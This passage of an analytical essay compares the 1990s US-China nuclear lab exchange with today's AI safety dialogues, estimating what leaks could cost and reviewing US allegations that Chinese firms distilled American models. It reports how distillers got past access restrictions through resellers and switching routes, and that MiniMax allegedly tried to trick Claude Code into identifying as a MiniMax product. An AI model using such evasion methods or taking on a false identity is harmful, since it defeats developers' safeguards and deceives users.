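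The US government approved a much narrower programme. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy to arrange scientific contacts limited at first to arms control and non-proliferation. Other subjects, such as chemical weapons or the environment, might follow case by case.

### The rules of the exchange

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is the fullest contemporary description of the exchange. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories, so she had reason to present the programme favourably. But she wrote before it became a scandal and had no accusations to answer.

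The American participants came from Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy also took part. The two sides wanted to develop technology for arms control, build trust by sharing information about how they ran nuclear facilities, and form lasting professional relationships. They stated that each would protect its own national security information.

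Scientists conducted the exchange without government officials in the meetings, but officials supervised it closely. The State Department chaired an oversight group that also included the Departments of Energy and Defense, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The group set policy and reviewed results. A committee of scientists from the three laboratories coordinated the American side. Each country supplied its own people and equipment, and no American money went to China, unlike in the much larger programme with Russia.

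Hecker found the bureaucracy "stifling". Los Alamos could not follow up the scientific subjects it had discussed with Chinese weapons researchers in October 1994, and it lost its close ties with them. A counterintelligence officer would probably have counted that as a success, because the rules moved contact away from people who designed warheads and towards people who guarded and measured nuclear material.

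### What the scientists did together

After workshops in 1996 and 1997, the laboratories chose as their main project a demonstration of how a country can keep count of its plutonium and enriched uranium and detect theft. In June 1998 the scientists spent a week showing Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to do both in a vault at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The Chinese side provided the vault, the nuclear material and instruments that measure it inside a closed container. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and software to keep track of the material.

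The division of equipment also limited what the Americans exposed. They were explaining how to guard plutonium or uranium in another country's vault, so they did not have to show their own vaults for the demonstration.

An export-control workshop in Beijing in August 1997 consisted mostly of talk. American scientists explained how they advised their government on which nuclear goods to restrict, reviewed export licences and trained customs officers. Eighteen members of the Chinese weapons academy travelled 28 hours to attend, in the week China issued new rules on nuclear exports. An academy representative said afterwards that China needed a similar system and that "the government has to listen to us". The US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into China's military nuclear establishment.

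The scientists also started a two-year comparison of methods that use air measurements to work out what a distant source has released. These methods would help to detect a secret nuclear test.

China turned down one proposal for security reasons. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both sides analyse the seismic signals from mining explosions, so that monitoring stations would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The weapons academy said this was outside its field. According to Prindle, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted China's nuclear tests, worried that the data could help outsiders calculate the size of past explosions. The data would have shown how Chinese rock transmits a shock. That information seems harmless by itself, but foreign governments could have combined it with the recordings they already had of the tests to make the calculation.

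The exchange ended after one large demonstration and a few workshops, and its effect on security in China is hard to judge. Hecker believes that this work and later civilian cooperation greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he admits that Americans are unsure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

### The Cox Report

The exchange ended because of a congressional investigation that was at first about satellite launches. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to find out whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories.

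The reason was a set of documents that an informant brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. They showed that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some information on seven American warheads in all. Notra Trulock, the Department of Energy's head of counterintelligence, blamed Chinese spying and lax security at the laboratories, and he became one of the committee's most important witnesses.

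The committee's classified report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of those designs in its next long-range missiles. It also criticised the laboratory exchange. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a reply from Lawrence Livermore, disputes the committee's suggestion that weapons scientists had been meeting without controls, and says that "elaborate controls" had existed from the beginning.

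Livermore was defending itself, but Prindle had described the same controls a year earlier, so they clearly existed. Neither document offers independent evidence of whether participants always followed them.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported weaknesses in the laboratories' handling of foreign visitors in 1988. In 1997 it found that Los Alamos and Sandia had run background checks on only a small share of visitors from countries that the government considered sensitive, including China, and that some visits touched on sensitive subjects without the required approval. The laboratories received thousands of foreign visitors a year for many kinds of research, very few of them through the arms-control exchange. The audits showed that someone gathering intelligence could easily have got in, but they did not show that anyone had taken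 anything.

### The damage assessment and the Stanford critique

The intelligence agencies made their own assessment of the damage, which a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed in April 1999. According to Hecker's summary of the panel's conclusions, China obtained classified information about American nuclear weapons by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads. This probably helped its scientists focus on promising approaches and save time. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and saw no sign yet that the stolen data had improved the weapons China had in service.

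In their published findings, the agencies also attributed China's progress to espionage, contact with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research. They said that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. This is probably the most important finding for understanding exchanges, because even people with access to the secret evidence could not measure how much scientific contact had helped.

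The Jeremiah panel nonetheless advised against abandoning contact. It recommended a separate study of the laboratories' formal and informal links with China and Russia, because those links might also improve the safety and control of nuclear weapons. Hecker writes that the government, and Congress in particular, ignored this advice.

Scholars at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation criticized the Cox Report more directly. They argued that it made sweeping claims without enough context for readers to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. They also said that some important facts were wrong and several conclusions unwarranted. One of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had long promoted scientific contact with China, and Hecker joined the centre in 2005. Their main point still holds despite this conflict of interest,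 because the intelligence agencies had also declined to say how much China learned from each kind of source.

### What leaked, and by which route

The public took the affair to be about one man, Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos. The government dismissed him days after the New York Times reported a breach there in March 1999. Nine months later, prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an insecure computer, but not with giving any of it to China. He spent months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to a single count and received an apology from the judge. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious. Lee committed them as an insider, which makes them much closer to Linwei Ding's copying at Google than to anything that happens at a workshop.

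A less famous case is a much better example of the risk from scientific contact. Peter Lee, another physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave lectures in China in 1985. Chinese scientists there simply asked him about using lasers to imitate nuclear explosions in the laboratory, and he answered, although the subject was then classified. He admitted this in a guilty plea in 1997. Hecker's statement that nobody has ever proved the sensational accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos is fair as a comment on the W88 affair, but Peter Lee did disclose secrets to Chinese scientists.

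| Information | Route | What is publicly established |
|---|---|---|
| Laser experiments that imitate nuclear explosions | Conversations and a lecture on a scientist's trip in 1985 | Peter Lee admitted the disclosure |
| Design information on the W88 and other warheads | Espionage, but by whom and from which place is unknown | China had the information; its value to the weapons programme is uncertain |
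| Rocket and missile know-how | Commercial satellite launches | Loral paid $14 million to settle export charges, and the government fined Hughes $32 million |
| Restricted files at Los Alamos | Wen Ho Lee's copying | He mishandled them; no proof that they reached China |
| Ways of organising research | Visits, study and work in the United States | Participants describe the transfer, but nobody has measured it |
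| Anything from the exchange of 1995–1998 | Workshops and joint projects | No known leak of classified information |

The exchange's clean record is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of safety. The exchange lasted only a few years, covered subjects of little use to a spy, and ended before the scientists reached anything more sensitive. A leak could also have gone undetected. Peter Lee's disclosure came to light 12 years after he made it, and only because he confessed.

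Hecker thinks the Chinese cared less about specific weapons data than about how Americans built and ran a scientific laboratory, because good methods stay useful after data goes out of date. Scientists who returned from the United States brought back more disciplined experiments and the habit of checking computer codes against them. The weapons academy later became a modern research laboratory on broadly American lines. He offers this as evidence against the claim that China succeeded simply by stealing. A security officer could reply that these methods were the most valuable thing transferred, and that no classification rule forbade sharing them. Most of this knowledge seems to have reached China through universities and long stays, though, rather than through the arms-control workshops.

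### After the exchange

American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese laboratories, and Beijing broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. The Cox Report had also embarrassed China's weapons scientists. Much of the Chinese public believed the accusation that the scientists' achievements rested on stolen American work, and some of the scientists felt that even their friends and relatives believed it.

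That resentment helped to block a revival. In 2004 the Chinese side said it would resume cooperation if Washington stated in writing that the earlier exchange had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to the first point but not the second. Civilian institutes carried on with less sensitive work, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's arsenal, was still calling for the laboratory exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

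China's weapons scientists were also working with Russia. Russian weapons scientists travelled to the Chinese academy in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in weapons research, and the cooperation was still going on in 2020. Judging from the open sources Hecker reviewed, it concentrated on science relevant to weapons, which the American exchange had avoided. Ending the American programme therefore did not isolate the academy, and the United States lost its best view inside it.

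Most of the remaining contact between the United States and China on nuclear security is now unofficial. In July 2026, experts met at a training centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. One of the organisers, the American non-profit NTI (2026), says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

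The lock is an attractive precedent because the Americans could explain it separately from the warhead. Some AI precautions are also separate from the model, so scientists can describe them in general terms without explaining how to train one. Examples include a hotline for incidents, a rule about who may use a dangerous model, and an alarm that sounds when somebody copies its weights. The 1998 vault demonstration may be an even better precedent, since an American expert could teach a Chinese company to guard its own weights while saying little about how American companies guard theirs.

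Unlike the locks on nuclear weapons, many AI safety methods, such as training on human feedback, change the model itself. RAND, which uses the locks as its main precedent, recognises this difference. The locks became harder to discuss as they moved deeper into the weapon. AI safety methods may also become harder to discuss if developers come to rely less on filters around a model and more on how they train it.

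Nuclear scientists also had clearer rules. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is produced, even if no official has marked it classified. Anyone at Los Alamos knew that warhead physics was off limits and that disclosing it could lead to prison. An AI engineer usually has only a confidentiality agreement, and must judge which of many small findings the company would want kept secret. Clear rules did not stop Peter Lee from disclosing secrets in a Beijing hotel room, but they did allow prosecutors to convict him for a conversation, which trade-secret law rarely allows.

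In the nuclear exchange, six government bodies supervised three government laboratories. No comparable arrangement exists for a researcher from a private AI company who accepts an invitation to a seminar, so we can infer little from the exchange's record about how safe a less supervised exchange would be.

A leaked idea is probably also easier to use in AI than in nuclear weapons. A weapons designer who hears a useful hint about a warhead eventually needs a nuclear test to be confident that it works. China stopped testing in 1996 after about 45 tests, compared with America's 1,054, and Hecker thinks this still limits how far Chinese designs can advance. An AI developer who hears that a certain mixture of training data works can try it on a small model, perhaps within days. The hint may be out of date in a year, but the developer will have used it by then.

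The Corson panel did not expect its reassuring conclusion to cover every technology. It described a small grey area where some limits on unclassified research might be justified. To fall into this area, a technology had to meet four conditions. It had to be developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application. It had to have direct military uses, or have both civilian and military uses and involve production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally strict controls.

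Advanced AI meets the first condition about as well as any technology could, and training methods seem to meet the second. The third depends on the finding, since a better way to report incidents would not help an army much but a better way to train hacking agents might. The fourth is the hardest for supporters of tight restrictions to show is met, because China has capable AI laboratories and many other ways to learn what American ones are doing.

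## How much an exchange adds to what China can learn by other means

The added intelligence value of an exchange is what it gives a collector sooner or better than other sources would. If Chinese developers are going to learn an American training method next month anyway, an engineer who explains it at a seminar today only lets them learn it a month sooner. Defenders of safety exchanges can argue that most leaks would be of this kind. RAND, which recommends caution, considers a version of this argument that China's researchers are highly skilled and will probably find most of the same technical secrets themselves, so secrecy may only delay them. It accepts part of the argument but thinks a delay of months could still be important.

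### Measuring the time lost

A simple measure multiplies the chance of a disclosure by the time it would save China:

expected lead lost = p × m

The expected loss from an exchange is the chance that someone discloses an item multiplied by the number of months until China would have learned it anyway. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an engineer reveals a training method during a dialogue. The expected loss is about nine days if Chinese developers would otherwise have needed six months to learn the method, and about a day and a half if they would have needed one month. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no measurements of either quantity for a real exchange.

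The value of m depends on all the other sources together. Imagine that China could learn the method in three ways: an American company publishes it, a Chinese team discovers it, or an employee takes it to a Chinese firm. Assume that each would take 12 months on average, is equally likely to happen in any month and does not depend on the others. The average wait for whichever comes first is then only four months:

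1 / (1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12) = 4

If the company decides never to publish, the average wait rises to six months. A conversation therefore becomes more valuable to a collector whenever another source closes.

The measure does not account for how important each item is. Twenty conversations that each save China 0.3 months add up to six months, but if they concern 20 minor methods, China's next model will not arrive half a year sooner. The measure also assumes that the listener recognises a useful remark and passes it to someone who can use it. It treats a 5 percent chance of losing six months as equal to a certain loss of nine days, although only the six-month loss might change who wins a close race. It does not cover access to people, because there is no date by which China would have found out anyway that a particular engineer is unhappy at work. It also leaves out what the West learns in return.

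### Publications and open-weight models

Published papers are the easiest source to obtain and, for safety research, often the best. A paper contains exact figures and sometimes code, whereas a listener remembers only roughly what a speaker said. A meeting can add results that are not yet in print and details left out of the paper. If a researcher describes a result that will be published in a month, China learns it at most a month early.

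Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. A Chinese engineer who downloads a model can examine its design, retrain it and run it without the developer's knowledge. In conversation, an engineer from the company could still reveal what data it used or which experiments failed, which the weights do not show. But Chinese companies also publish strong open-weight models and can learn from each other's. A US government centre judged one of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

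### Hiring, insiders and intrusion

Hiring probably transfers practical skill better than any meeting. Someone who has trained models at an American laboratory for three years knows which shortcuts fail, and can sit beside new colleagues and correct their mistakes. This is usually legal, although a confidentiality agreement may limit what the employee can share. Yu Xie's group counted nearly 20,000 departing scientists of Chinese descent, but they came from many fields, so the figure does not show how much AI know-how went with them. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date, so a collector who wants to know about this month's experiments needs someone who still works at the laboratory.

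An insider can supply that, along with documents too long to memorise, as Linwei Ding's copying at Google showed. But a collector must find a suitable insider who is willing to risk prison.

Hackers can steal information without an employee's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of analysis, the group knew the system's design, its parts and suppliers, and details of a product that the manufacturer had not announced. This is far more than a guest could have learned from conversation over dinner. The thieves were not Chinese and their victim was not an AI laboratory, so the case shows what intrusion can supply but does not show how often China succeeds at it.

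The same group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used this access to direct guests to malicious software. An exchange could make that sort of operation easier, since a hacker who had the list of participants and their hotel would know where to look. A collector might then gain a lot from the meeting even if the conversation revealed little of value. The simple measure doesn't capture this because it counts only what people say.

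### What the American agencies allege about distillation

Distillation needs neither an insider nor a break-in, and it is the source that American officials have described in most detail. The White House accused China of it in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a similar accusation and added which American models each company used and for what.

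The agencies accuse six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, the six have used millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

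American AI companies restrict access from China, so the accused firms allegedly buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If an American company blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also test the answers for tampering by the American company.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek sought help with legal tasks, writing and agents, while Moonshot sought help with software engineering and mathematics. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

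One allegation gives a rough idea of how small m can be. The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to train its Kimi K3 model. The advisory appeared on 8 September, so if the agencies are right, a Chinese company was learning from a new American model within three months of its release.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The agencies' description of each company includes no server logs or account records. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but do not publish their evidence for this. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 existed. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that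 anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to use it.

Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, rejected the accusation as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Chinese officials do not deny that their companies use distillation. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

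The account of that meeting comes from a Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The investigation is also the best independent evidence of distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers who have American models answer questions and write code, and companies that build software to automate the process. This is strong evidence that the practice is common in China, but it does not confirm the number of requests or the use of fraudulent accounts. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

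### The laboratories' own figures

The figures for the scale of distillation come mainly from the American companies. Anthropic published its first set in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had run a distillation campaign, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It gave a larger figure in September, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

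| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts Anthropic called fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
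| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their figures should not be added together. At the peak, Anthropic counted nearly three million exchanges a day. That averages more than 800 a day for each of about 3,500 accounts, far more than an ordinary subscriber would type.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

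Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's, but the company has not published the underlying records. It also has a stake in the matter, because it sells access to Claude and supports American restrictions on chip exports, which it says distillation undermines.

OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models this way.

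Some of what distillers allegedly took resembles what a collector might seek at a safety meeting, such as how a laboratory instructs its raters. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which gave it a working rater without anyone having to explain the instructions. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to finished answers, which gave it training material for its own reasoning models.

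This source may be getting harder to use. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) put the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent, based on early evidence. At those rates, between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges from a campaign of 151 million would still get through. Distillers can also switch to other companies' models. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited people with direct knowledge of the matter who said that many Chinese developers had turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

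Even a perfect distillation campaign can only copy how a released model behaves. It cannot reveal how the developer trained the model, which attempts failed or what the next model can do, so a conversation could still add information on those subjects.

### How far China is behind

The American lead gives a rough idea of how large m can be. If Chinese models reach each level of ability a few months after American ones, Chinese developers have typically found some way to match the important methods within that time. A particular method could take them longer to match, and they may never need it if they have a good substitute.

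Lim and Kok wrote in September 2026 that observers saw China as slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge. That could mean a gap of two months or eight, and the gap also depends on the skill measured, since a Chinese model may match an American one at programming but lag in other areas. Comparisons of released models also leave out both sides' unreleased work, which an intelligence collector would most want to know about.

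Distillation further complicates the comparison. The NSA, FBI and CISA say it has helped Chinese companies narrow the gap (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*). If so, Chinese laboratories may be better at matching American models than at discovering new methods, and m could be longer for an unpublished method than the gap between products suggests. The Tribune reported that Anthropic has also alleged that some questions put to Moonshot's Kimi models went to Claude. If so, testers who received Claude's answers would overrate Kimi.

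In January 2025 RAND thought the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety research. Concordia AI has since found that the number of papers on the safety of advanced AI published in China each month rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. At that rate, monthly output would double in about 15 months.

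The increase in papers makes it more likely that Chinese researchers will find a given safety method without help, though the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Companies seem slower to apply such work. Only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. An American engineer might therefore teach a Chinese company more about running safety tests than about the research behind them.

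### When a few months could be decisive

RAND's main reply to the limited-value argument is that a technical lead of months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. If AI systems that help with research tripled the pace of American progress, keeping a method secret for six months would protect as much progress as 18 months of secrecy did before. But China's laboratories might also speed up and find the method sooner, so RAND's reply is strongest if only one side has such systems.

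It also depends on what the speaker discloses. A few months' notice of a better way to automate AI research could matter a great deal, unlike the same notice of a better form for reporting incidents. When a disclosure could matter that much, a government that fears losing the race should base its policy on the 5 percent chance of a serious leak rather than on the average loss of nine days. That is a good reason to keep a few subjects out of these meetings altogether, but it is not an argument against the rest of the agenda.

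### Fragments

Critics can also argue, as Canada's security service does, that a collector does not need to hear a whole secret. Distillation is a large-scale example. Anthropic points out that a single request may look harmless, and that the pattern appears only when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from coordinated accounts.

How much a disclosed detail helps a rival depends on how it interacts with the details the rival still lacks. Suppose a training method has three settings, each with ten possible values, and a rival knows everything else about it. If the settings work only in the right combination, the rival faces 1,000 possibilities. If an engineer mentions one setting in conversation, 100 remain, and mentioning a second leaves ten. If the rival can instead adjust each setting separately, there are only 30 values to try, and learning the first setting saves just ten tests.

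The argument therefore holds for methods whose parts depend closely on each other, as long as the collector already has most of the parts. It also partly supports the defenders' case. If the other parts came from papers, former employees and open-weight models, those sources supplied most of the method, and one of them might have supplied the missing part too. American intelligence agencies could not work out how much each source contributed to China's warheads, and outsiders are unlikely to do better for China's AI.

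### Failed experiments and practical skill

Papers usually describe what worked. In conversation, researchers also talk about expensive ideas that failed, which can save a rival time. Suppose a Chinese team is considering ten approaches, only one of which works, and needs a month to test each. If it tries them in random order, it will find the right one after 5.5 months on average. If an American visitor mentions that four of the others don't work, the average falls to 3.5 months.

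That two-month saving would be hard to get from a published paper or an American model's answers. But an approach may fail at one laboratory because of a programming error or because the model was too small, and the listener can rarely find out the reason over coffee. A careful team might therefore postpone testing the four approaches rather than skip it.

Practical skill is harder to pass on in a few days. A researcher learns to rescue a training run that has started to go wrong by watching many runs, and a colleague would have to work alongside that researcher to learn the same skill. The Chinese nuclear scientists who brought home better laboratory habits learned them mostly through long stays and study in the United States. The objection that exchanges pass on practical skill is therefore stronger against joint experiments and long research visits than against a two-day dialogue.

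### As other sources close

Leading laboratories also publish less about their best models than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. Companies now also hide much of their models' reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. As the example with three sources showed, each such step lengthens the time China would need to learn the same things by other means, and so makes a careless remark more valuable. Critics are right that an exchange that was harmless in 2020 may carry more risk now.

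In safety exchanges, this concern varies by subject. Many safety researchers still publish their methods, but safety work overlaps with commercial secrets in methods for improving a model after its initial training, so the concern is greater there.

### Professors and laboratory staff

The expected loss varies greatly by speaker. A professor who works with published models mostly knows things that are in print or soon will be. If there is a 5 percent chance that the professor discloses a result one month before publication, the expected loss is 0.05 months. For an equally discreet engineer who knows an unpublished method that China would need six months to find, the expected loss is six times as large. If the employer's preparation lowers the engineer's chance of disclosure to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.06 months, almost the same as for the professor.

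An exchange adds most when it reveals what an unreleased model can do. A collector cannot learn anything certain about such a model from papers or distillation. If a company plans to release a model in four months, an engineer who mentions that it can break into well-defended networks gives the listener four months' notice. Otherwise, only an insider, a hacker or another careless colleague could provide that information so early.

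A job title is an imperfect guide to what someone knows. Some professors test unreleased models for companies or work for them part-time, so for this purpose they count as laboratory staff. An engineer who left a laboratory two years ago may know little that is still secret. How much an exchange adds also depends on who is listening. A foreign-policy scholar may not notice a valuable remark about training data, but an engineer from a Chinese AI company could test it the following week.

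## What Western governments learn from the same meetings

Chinese participants also reveal things at these meetings, and some former American officials think this is a good reason to keep talking. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in San Francisco on 9 July 2026 that dialogue gives Washington a view of where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has worked or failed. Chow quoted her as saying that a government that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

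Chu was talking about official dialogue, and her time as attaché ended long before ChatGPT was released. People who have attended unofficial AI dialogues with Chinese experts can describe more precisely what they learned.

### What American participants heard

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has taken part in track II talks on military AI. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), he says that Chinese participants have recently begun to admit that their country is behind in some areas, but still want to talk because so much is at stake. The admission reveals only a little about Chinese capabilities, since it is vague and outside observers already thought China was slightly behind. The change in attitude is more informative. American negotiators could infer from it that Chinese experts are willing to discuss the risks before their country has caught up,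 which they could not have learned by comparing models.

R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ryan Hass of Brookings are former officials with seven years' experience of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said they had heard real concern from Chinese and other experts that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. He was more struck to hear from Beijing that AI is moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up. Americans say this about their own government so often that it is a cliché, but Edelman considers it a "really important statement" from the Chinese side.

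Other participants learned about each side's priorities. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told KPBS that his dialogue on economics and AI provides "a sort of road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. American participants tend to worry about hacking and loss of control of AI, while the Chinese side thinks more about regime stability and making hardware domestically. A US official who knew this would expect a proposal on chips to cause more trouble than one on bioterrorism.

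Governments can also use the meetings to find out what the other side would accept. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council when direct military talks broke down in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beran says the administration used track II meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks in 2023. Shanahan similarly credits years of quiet track II work for the leaders' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but his claim is harder to check because the leaders might have agreed anyway. Beran's example is better evidence because she saw from inside the government how it used the meetings.

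All of these people attend or run dialogues, so they have some reason to think well of the talks. Their Chinese counterparts also know that Americans are listening. A remark is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Admissions of weakness often pass this test, but China objects to American chip controls, and its case against them is more sympathetic if it appears to be behind. Hass adds that progress over the seven years has been "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing. The US government also gains little if nobody in it is paying attention, and some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with track II talks than its predecessors did.

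### Beijing's warnings about foreign spies

Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would not surprise China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which warns Chinese scientists about foreigners in much the same terms as American agencies use about China. In a June 2025 post, it told travellers not to disclose their employer or research field and, once home, to report any approach by a foreign intelligence service. In a post that August, it said foreign agencies use academic exchanges to recruit people. It gave the example of a researcher who accepted paid consulting work from a spy he had met while touring a foreign university, sold classified data and was arrested. The Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* describes both posts.

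The warnings continued in 2026. In January the MSS accused foreign organisations of using academic cooperation to obtain biological samples and genetic data, sometimes by offering Chinese institutions money or equipment, according to Anews' *China warns of foreign misuse of research ties to obtain biological samples* (2026). In May it listed AI among the industries that foreign spies target, according to *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* in the state-run Global Times.

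The Chinese warning most relevant to safety exchanges concerned elicitation and came on 3 June 2026, by chance the same day as the Five Eyes bulletin about Chinese recruiters. According to Global Times' *Ministry of State Security article warns researchers about unintentional leaks*, the MSS said that some Chinese researchers at overseas forums and online seminars casually give away technical principles or process details when foreign participants ask targeted technical questions, and that a passing remark may become valuable intelligence.

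Later that month the MSS published a case much like what the Five Eyes bulletin describes, with the nationalities reversed. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher at a foreign university met a man who claimed to manage projects for an investment consulting firm. The man befriended him with dinners, gifts and trips, praised his talent and hired him as a consultant on topics in the researcher's field. The researcher disclosed details of Chinese projects before he realised what was happening. He then rejected the recruitment attempt and reported it, and the authorities did not hold him liable, according to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026).

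Outsiders can't verify these stories, and the Jamestown Foundation thinks the ministry's posts are partly meant to instil suspicion of the United States and the West. But the worry has a basis, since the CIA published two recruitment videos aimed at Chinese nationals on 1 May 2025. None of the MSS or American cases described here involved an AI safety exchange.

### Limits on travel by AI staff

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that travellers would divulge confidential information about China's progress, or that the US would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US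 travel*, this was advice rather than a formal ban, and it came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province.

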